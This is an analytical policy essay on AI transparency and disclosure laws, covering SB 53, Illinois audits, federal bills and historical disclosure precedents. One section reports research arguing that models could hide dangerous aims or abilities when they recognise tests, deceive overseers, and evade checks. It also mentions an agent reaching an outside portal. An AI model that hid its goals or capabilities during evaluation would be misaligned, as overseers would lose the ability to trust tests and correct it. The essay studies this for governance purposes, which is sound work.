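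For this to work, California has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be. A verifier can check only specific promises, but if the state prescribes too much detail, developers could have to keep running tests that are no longer useful for newer models. The state could let developers choose their tests but require each framework to specify the test, the result that would cause concern and the person who decides.

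The report also considers how officials should decide which incident reports need attention first. A short statement that an agent "accessed an external system" could describe a harmless mistake or an attack on a hospital. Carnegie wants California to make sure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. An easy first step would be a standard set of follow-up questions about what the model did, whether it could happen again and who else is exposed.

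Third, they want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", because a public body can't verify a claim about a model without people who know how to test one. Such people are scarce, as the report's list of contributors illustrates. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives the incident reports. The report discloses all of these moves. A state that wants independent assessors will have to compete with AI companies for the same people.

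Under California's law, officials can read incident reports, listen to whistleblowers and sue over false statements, but so far no outsider routinely checks whether a developer followed its framework. Illinois comes closer to having such a check.

### What tests of behaviour can't prove

These checks would have limited value if the underlying tests could not support the developer's claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests cannot support some of the most important claims. Testers normally give a model tasks and observe what it does. A model that hides a dangerous aim whenever it recognises a test will produce the same record as a model without that aim, so testers cannot tell from the record which one they have.

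The argument affects some claims much more than others:

| Claim | Can tests of behaviour support it? |
|---|---|
| The model's bias or error rate stays within a stated limit | Yes |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes, one clear success is enough |
| The model has no hidden objective | No |
| The model does not deceive its overseers | No |

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder to check. Seth and Sankarapu accept tests as evidence that a model lacks a narrow capability, but not that it lacks a catastrophic one, since a model may fail a test because it is hiding its ability or because the testers prompted it poorly.

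Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary texts, comparing the access to a model that a verifier would need to check what each text requires with the access verifiers usually get. They call the difference the "audit gap" and rated it as severe for SB 53. That rating is debatable, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, but doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden aims. They also checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text.

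Their remedy is to examine the model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, a simple classifier using this activity detected 95 to 99 per cent of a model's deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of its honest ones. They propose a voluntary pilot in which an independent verifier repeats such measurements in a secure computing environment and publishes the result, even if unfavourable. They admit that the methods are immature and the full set of measurements is not yet practical on the largest models. Verifiers would also need access to the model's internals, which they rarely get.

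Tests can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose regulators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and it then passes 100 independent tests. If a model with such an aim would fail to recognise one test in 20, and would misbehave in the tests it didn't recognise, its chance of passing all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, and the regulators' estimate should fall below 0.1 per cent. If it would fail to recognise only one test in 10,000, it would almost certainly pass them all, and the estimate should stay at about 10 per cent. The value of the tests therefore depends on how often models recognise them, which is hard to measure and may change with each new model.

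A developer can limit what a model is able to do without knowing its goals. OpenAI could have kept its agent out of the Medicare portal by blocking its access to outside websites. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such controls address a different question, because they reduce the risk only while they work, whereas laws often concern the model itself. That is true of some laws, but SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it manages the risk that a model will get round oversight, and the developer could do this by describing its controls well. An auditor could also test the controls by trying to reach an outside website from inside the agent's environment.

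## Whether transparency requirements reduce societal risk

Auditors, reporting deadlines and whistleblowers can make a developer's disclosures more reliable. But even reliable disclosures don't reduce the danger to the public unless someone who reads them can act on them. Almost everyone in this dispute supports some disclosure, but they disagree about which of the five steps from disclosure to lower risk fails in practice and how legislators should fix it.

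### Disclosure as a way to gather evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* examines older industries, including tobacco. By the 1950s cigarette makers had good evidence that smoking caused cancer, but they denied it in public and paid for research that cast doubt on it. Legislators spent decades arguing over facts that the companies already had. Supporters of California's SB 53 want such facts about AI to become public earlier. A disclosure rule is also easier to correct than a detailed safety rule, because a legislature can simply repeal a reporting requirement that proves useless.

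These supporters don't claim that disclosure is enough. The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, praises a federal bill for building "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure" that keeps Congress, the courts and the public informed. They see disclosures as mostly for officials and lawmakers, who may take years to act.

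Pollution law shows that disclosure can lead to regulation. In 1989 the US government published its first national figures on toxic emissions, which showed that factories had released about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in one year. Members of Congress cited the figure in debates over the Clean Air Act, and in 1990 Congress amended the act to regulate 189 hazardous pollutants. Congress had other reasons to act, such as acid rain, but the figures made the problem hard to deny. This approach is harder to apply to AI because evidence about a model may be out of date before a bill passes, whereas a factory's emissions in 1989 were a good guide to its emissions in 1990.

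### Disclosure without the power to stop anything

*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. The most important one here is that transparency can be disconnected from power. If people learn about a harm and nobody has to respond, they may conclude that complaining is pointless. The paper also argues that people can see inside a system without understanding it, because its effects depend on the institutions around it. A claimant could read all of a benefits agency's ranking code without discovering that a flag stops her payments for three weeks.

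*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal by campaigners, says there has been "one disclosure after another of models behaving dangerously" but no system to prevent the next incident. It calls for federal agencies to define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, and to set the safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and check the safeguards during development.

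In September 2026 twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and called on the government to set them. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

Others would go as far as requiring licences. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale (2024) argue that developers should have to justify a high-risk system before selling it, so that regulators no longer have to prove harm afterwards. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licences for advanced models in 2023. According to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, the two senators were pressing for a vote on their current AI bill in September.

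SB 53 illustrates the problem these critics describe. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but the law gives no official the power to take a dangerous model offline.

A licensing office would struggle to decide what to require. Biologists can assign a germ to a safety level because they know how it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. Nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous a model is, and tests of behaviour can't rule out a hidden aim. To develop such a measure, the office would need records of failed safeguards and near misses, which make up much of what disclosure laws collect. Supporters of licensing and supporters of disclosure therefore disagree less about the goal than about which steps should come first and how much time is left.

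### Small firms, trade secrets and dangerous details

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to suspend key parts of the AI Act for two years. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and would make Europe less competitive.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. A small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Mueller took the underlying figures from a study for the European Commission. Some of the researchers behind that study objected in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (Laurer, Renda and Yeung, 2021), pointing out that the costs apply only to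 high-risk systems, a small part of the market, and that the largest item was a quality management system, which many firms already have. Both estimates were made for the Commission's first draft of the Act, and they reveal little about the cost of transparency because most of the money would go on managing and testing systems rather than disclosing information about them.

The burden of a transparency law depends mostly on whom it covers. California's AB 2013, on training data, has no size threshold, so a start-up has to publish the same kind of summary as OpenAI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gave this as a reason for a federal law that would replace it and require reports only from the leading developers. SB 53 avoids most of the problem. If a company with $500 million in annual revenue spent $2 million a year on its framework and reports, that would be 0.4 per cent of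 its revenue.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection to disclosing some facts than others, as the dispute over xAI's training data showed. The worry that disclosure could reveal dangerous details is more serious, and chemical plants offer a precedent. In the 1990s, American law required thousands of plants to describe their worst possible accident, including how far a toxic cloud could spread. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to put these descriptions online, but the FBI and others warned that terrorists could use them to choose targets. Congress restricted access in 1999. Since then, members of the public have been able to read the descriptions for up to ten plants a month in government reading rooms, where they can take notes but not make copies.

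AI regulators could likewise make descriptions of how testers got past a model's safeguards available only in reading rooms. Fewer people would read them, just as a parent who lives near a chemical plant may never visit a reading room. But vetted researchers could still read them, and an attacker would have to go there in person.

Publishing true figures can also do harm, because people may change their behavior to make the figures look better. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart surgeons' patients. *Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere, and found that surgeons operated on healthier patients after publication began and that sicker patients did worse. An AI developer could similarly improve its published figures by choosing easier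 tests.

### Documents in place of safety

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then arranges its work to leave a trail that auditors can follow, which reassures everyone but may not make the work any safer. For example, the auditor who found the missing June assessment at the CV vendor did her job well, but the program still ranked parents too low.

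Symbolic compliance does more harm when judges accept the documents as proof of compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Lauren Edelman and colleagues coded 1,024 federal workplace discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely to accept such proof over time. If courts treated published safety frameworks the same way, a developer could cite its framework in its defense after an accident. The risk would then be harder to address than if the developer had published nothing.

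But some of these office routines do change behaviour. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which measures brought more women and Black employees into management. Diversity training had little effect, and the broadest gains came where employers had made a person or a committee responsible for results. This is evidence for appointing an executive risk officer, a role that most safety frameworks lack.

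The best evidence on audits comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state regulator and 473 factories, and report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.

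When factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were often higher. Under the new system tested in an experiment, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Power's worry was therefore justified, but the problem had a remedy. Illinois is about to let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. The remedy may not work as well for AI, because Gujarat's auditors were checking a number against a legal limit, and AI auditors have no such number or limit to use.

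### Toxic emissions and tap water

The emissions figures that influenced Congress came from the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Larger factories must report how much of each of several hundred chemicals they release every year. The government publishes the amounts, but the inventory does not limit them.

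Investors were among the first to react. James Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, examined the share prices of 436 companies on the day the first figures came out. Companies that had reported emissions lost an average of $4.1 million in market value, compared with what their shares' usual relationship to the market would predict. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the forty companies with the largest share price falls later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries.

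Total reported releases fell by about 45 per cent in the inventory's first decade. Many writers have credited disclosure with this, but there are several reasons to credit it with less:

- The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 forced some of the cuts.
- Factories that fall below a reporting threshold drop out of the figures, even if they still pollute. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Lori Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.
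- Factories estimate most of their own emissions. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that air monitors did not always confirm the large drops that factories had reported.

Nobody had collected comparable figures before the law, so researchers can't tell how fast emissions were already falling. Disclosure probably lowered emissions, but by much less than 45 per cent.

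A 1996 law required American water suppliers to give their customers an annual report that included any breach of drinking water standards. Larger suppliers had to mail it to every customer, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods, such as a newspaper notice. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) used this difference to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It found that the duty to mail reports reduced larger suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

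This result suggests that disclosure can work even when people cannot switch suppliers, since few households can choose their water company. They can still complain to the company and to the local politicians who often run it. The result also gives some support to the organisations behind the ARI letter, because the reports told customers whenever their supplier had broken a binding limit. A breach is much easier to complain about than a figure with no limit to compare it with.

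### Los Angeles restaurants, twice

Hygiene grades in restaurant windows in Los Angeles should be the easiest case for disclosure. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that hygiene scores rose after Los Angeles County introduced the grades, and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. They also compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and found that the grades had reduced admissions by about 20 per cent. Supporters of disclosure cited this for years as a model of success.

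Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the question in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, with more hospital data and records of reported illnesses. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Admissions were bound to fall when the outbreak ended. They then ran the same comparison for other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading. The "effect" appeared there too, so the grades can't have caused it.

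Restaurant grades may still have some benefit despite the findings of Ho and colleagues. Restaurants may well have become cleaner, and most people with food poisoning never go to hospital. But although the first four steps of the cycle all seemed to work in Los Angeles, after twenty years researchers still couldn't show that fewer people fell seriously ill. The effect of an AI transparency law on a much rarer harm would probably be even harder to measure.

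### The follow-up on face analysis

The best-known evidence in AI that publicity changes products comes from audits of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

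| Company | Errors for darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5 per cent | 4.1 per cent |
| Microsoft | 20.8 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| IBM | 34.7 per cent | 17.0 per cent |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 per cent |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 per cent |

The named companies improved within months, and in August 2018 all of them did better than Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named. That fits the idea that naming companies led them to improve, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time. Those two might have improved just as much from a worse start, or not at all. The named companies could also fix the problem cheaply, by retraining the software on more varied pictures.

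The later history is more mixed. *Saving Face* (2020) warned that companies may fix only the task and the groups that an audit covers. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police until Congress passed a law regulating it. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely, and in 2022 Microsoft began to withdraw the feature that guessed people's sex. But in 2023 IBM signed a contract to work on a British government biometrics platform that includes face matching.

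Meanwhile, police forces kept using other companies' facial recognition software to identify suspects, which is a different task from guessing their sex. By January 2025 *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match. One of them, Robert Williams, sued Detroit, and a 2024 settlement bars the city's police from arresting anyone based on a match alone. The audits improved several products, but Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition because of a lawsuit.

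### Readers, power and visible harm

Much of the difference between these cases depends on whether someone who can understand the disclosure reads it, whether that person can act on it, and whether anyone can measure the harm.

| Disclosure | Who reads it | What they can do | What outsiders can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Diners | Eat elsewhere | Hygiene, but illness only poorly |
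| Toxic emissions | Investors, residents, lawmakers | Sell shares, protest, pass laws | Some emissions, but disease hardly at all |
| Water reports | Customers | Complain to the supplier | Breaches of a legal limit |
| Face analysis audits | Journalists, corporate customers, the companies | Embarrass the company or buy elsewhere | Error rates |
| New York's hiring audits | Researchers, lawyers, a few applicants | Sue, but seldom avoid the software | Impact ratios, with many gaps |
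| AI safety frameworks | Officials, researchers, rival developers | Fine a developer for breaking its own rules | Some incidents, but no catastrophe so far |

The table also shows where the main dispute about frontier models lies. Supporters of SB 53 expect officials to read the disclosures and think the authority to act on them can come later. Campaigners for binding standards think disclosure will change nothing without that authority. Power and Edelman would first ask whether the disclosures are accurate and complete. Zhu found that companies clearly announced only about a third of their material changes, which suggests that this worry is justified.

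For social harms, the first condition is often the least well met. Canada publishes its departments' impact assessments, but Das and colleagues found visa applicants on Reddit guessing at the criteria. In New York, few employers publicly posted an audit. Companies scored badly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index on disclosing how many people use their models and for what, so even experts have little information about use.

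### Why nobody has measured the effect on severe risk

No study has yet isolated the effect of a transparency requirement on the risk of an AI catastrophe, mainly because such events are rare. Even if SB 53 halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from 82 per cent to 90 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the law had reduced the risk.

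Researchers could count near misses instead, but a reporting law also makes companies look harder for them. Suppose that in one year models break into 100 outside systems, and developers discover and report 20 of the break-ins. The next year there are 60 break-ins, and developers report 45. Reports have more than doubled, although break-ins have fallen by 40 per cent.

There is no good comparison group either. About a dozen companies have published frameworks, most of them before any law required it, and they sell their models across the country. A developer is unlikely to run one safety programme for California and another for Ohio. The Massachusetts study had a comparison group because hundreds of water suppliers fell on either side of a size threshold. Hardly any developers are just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and those that are may build quite different models.

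A regulator could still run an experiment within companies, modeled on the one in Gujarat. Suppose twelve developers have each made 40 commitments that an auditor can check, 480 in all. The regulator picks half of each developer's commitments at random and announces that it will publish the results for those in six months. It then assigns auditors to check all 480 in confidence. If developers have broken 48 of the 240 unannounced commitments but only 29 of the announced ones, the prospect of publication probably made them more careful.

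In this experiment, a developer might move staff from the unannounced commitments to the announced ones, which would exaggerate the effect. The experiment would also test only whether publicity makes companies keep their promises, not whether those promises prevent disasters. Government testers could get closer to answering the second question by attacking each company's safeguards every few months with undisclosed methods and recording how often they succeed. They would have to begin before a new duty applies, to provide a baseline. It is too late for that in California, but not for Illinois's audits in 2028 or for a federal law.

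### The federal bills of 2026

Several members of Congress proposed such a law in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. LawAI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for the most advanced models, but argued that Congress should not pass it without stronger federal powers and a narrower override of state law.

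Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the parts on frontier models. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The table compares the act with two other proposals, using details from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026); *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report; and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

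| | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September | SAFE AI Act outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Obernolte and Trahan | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| Main duties | Published frameworks, model reports, audits and incident reports | A duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Frameworks, incident reports and outside checks |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, for certain models judged unsafe | Yes, for a serious and immediate danger |
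| State laws | Overrides those on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws | Lets states go further |

All three would let the government stop a dangerous model, which none of the state laws allows. Campaigners for binding power have largely persuaded the people drafting federal bills on this point.

The FRONTIER Act shows how disclosure and power could work together. Its tiers are based on spending as well as revenue. Developers must publish a framework and undergo an annual audit if they have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would therefore have to publish a framework, although SB 53 exempts it. Small firms without such budgets are exempt from both duties, which answers most of the complaint about the burden on them.

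The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, which the Commerce Department would license and oversee. Its staff could read unredacted records at any time. If they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary, who could order it suspended or restricted. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could challenge either. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Breaking the publication rules could cost $1 million a day, so a thirty-day violation could bring a penalty thirty times California's maximum.

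The verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goes beyond checking whether a company has kept its own promises. But nobody knows how to quantify either the benefits or the risk, and the developer would be paying the verifiers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

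The Senate negotiators have not published a text, and Stan reports that they disagree over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

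These bills are unlikely to pass in their present form because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it. In November, Trahan announced an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text still to come (Targeted News Service). Senate Democrats, who will hold the majority from January, are debating how to move quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the party's leaders asking for a plan that supports third-party evaluation and holds AI companies accountable (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also suggested that they consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, a step that would require more than disclosure rules.

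### Pre-emption of state law

Under the US Constitution, a federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. CSIS notes that a federal framework could cut compliance costs. It also notes that the state laws that passed were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. For frontier models, though, the savings would currently be small, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that a developer could satisfy most of them by following the strictest version of each duty.

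The June draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, including California's AB 2013. Opponents fear they would lose more than they gain. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling" and that overriding the states would be a "generational mistake". States are arguably a useful backstop, since they passed the first frontier laws while Congress passed none. They are less useful for testing different rules, because the same dozen developers are subject to every state's rules at once.

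The narrower FRONTIER Act explicitly targets the three states' frontier laws but preserves general laws, protections for minors and rules on how organisations use AI. New York City could presumably keep its hiring audits, because Local Law 144 regulates employers, not developers. California could probably also keep AB 2013, which concerns training data, not catastrophic risk.

The timing of pre-emption could matter as much as its scope. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for verifiers. If it took effect on 1 March 2027 and pre-empted state law at once, those rules would not be due until 28 August, and agencies often miss such deadlines. Europe's standards bodies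 missed theirs by more than a year. Congress could close this gap by adding a sentence that ends each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins.
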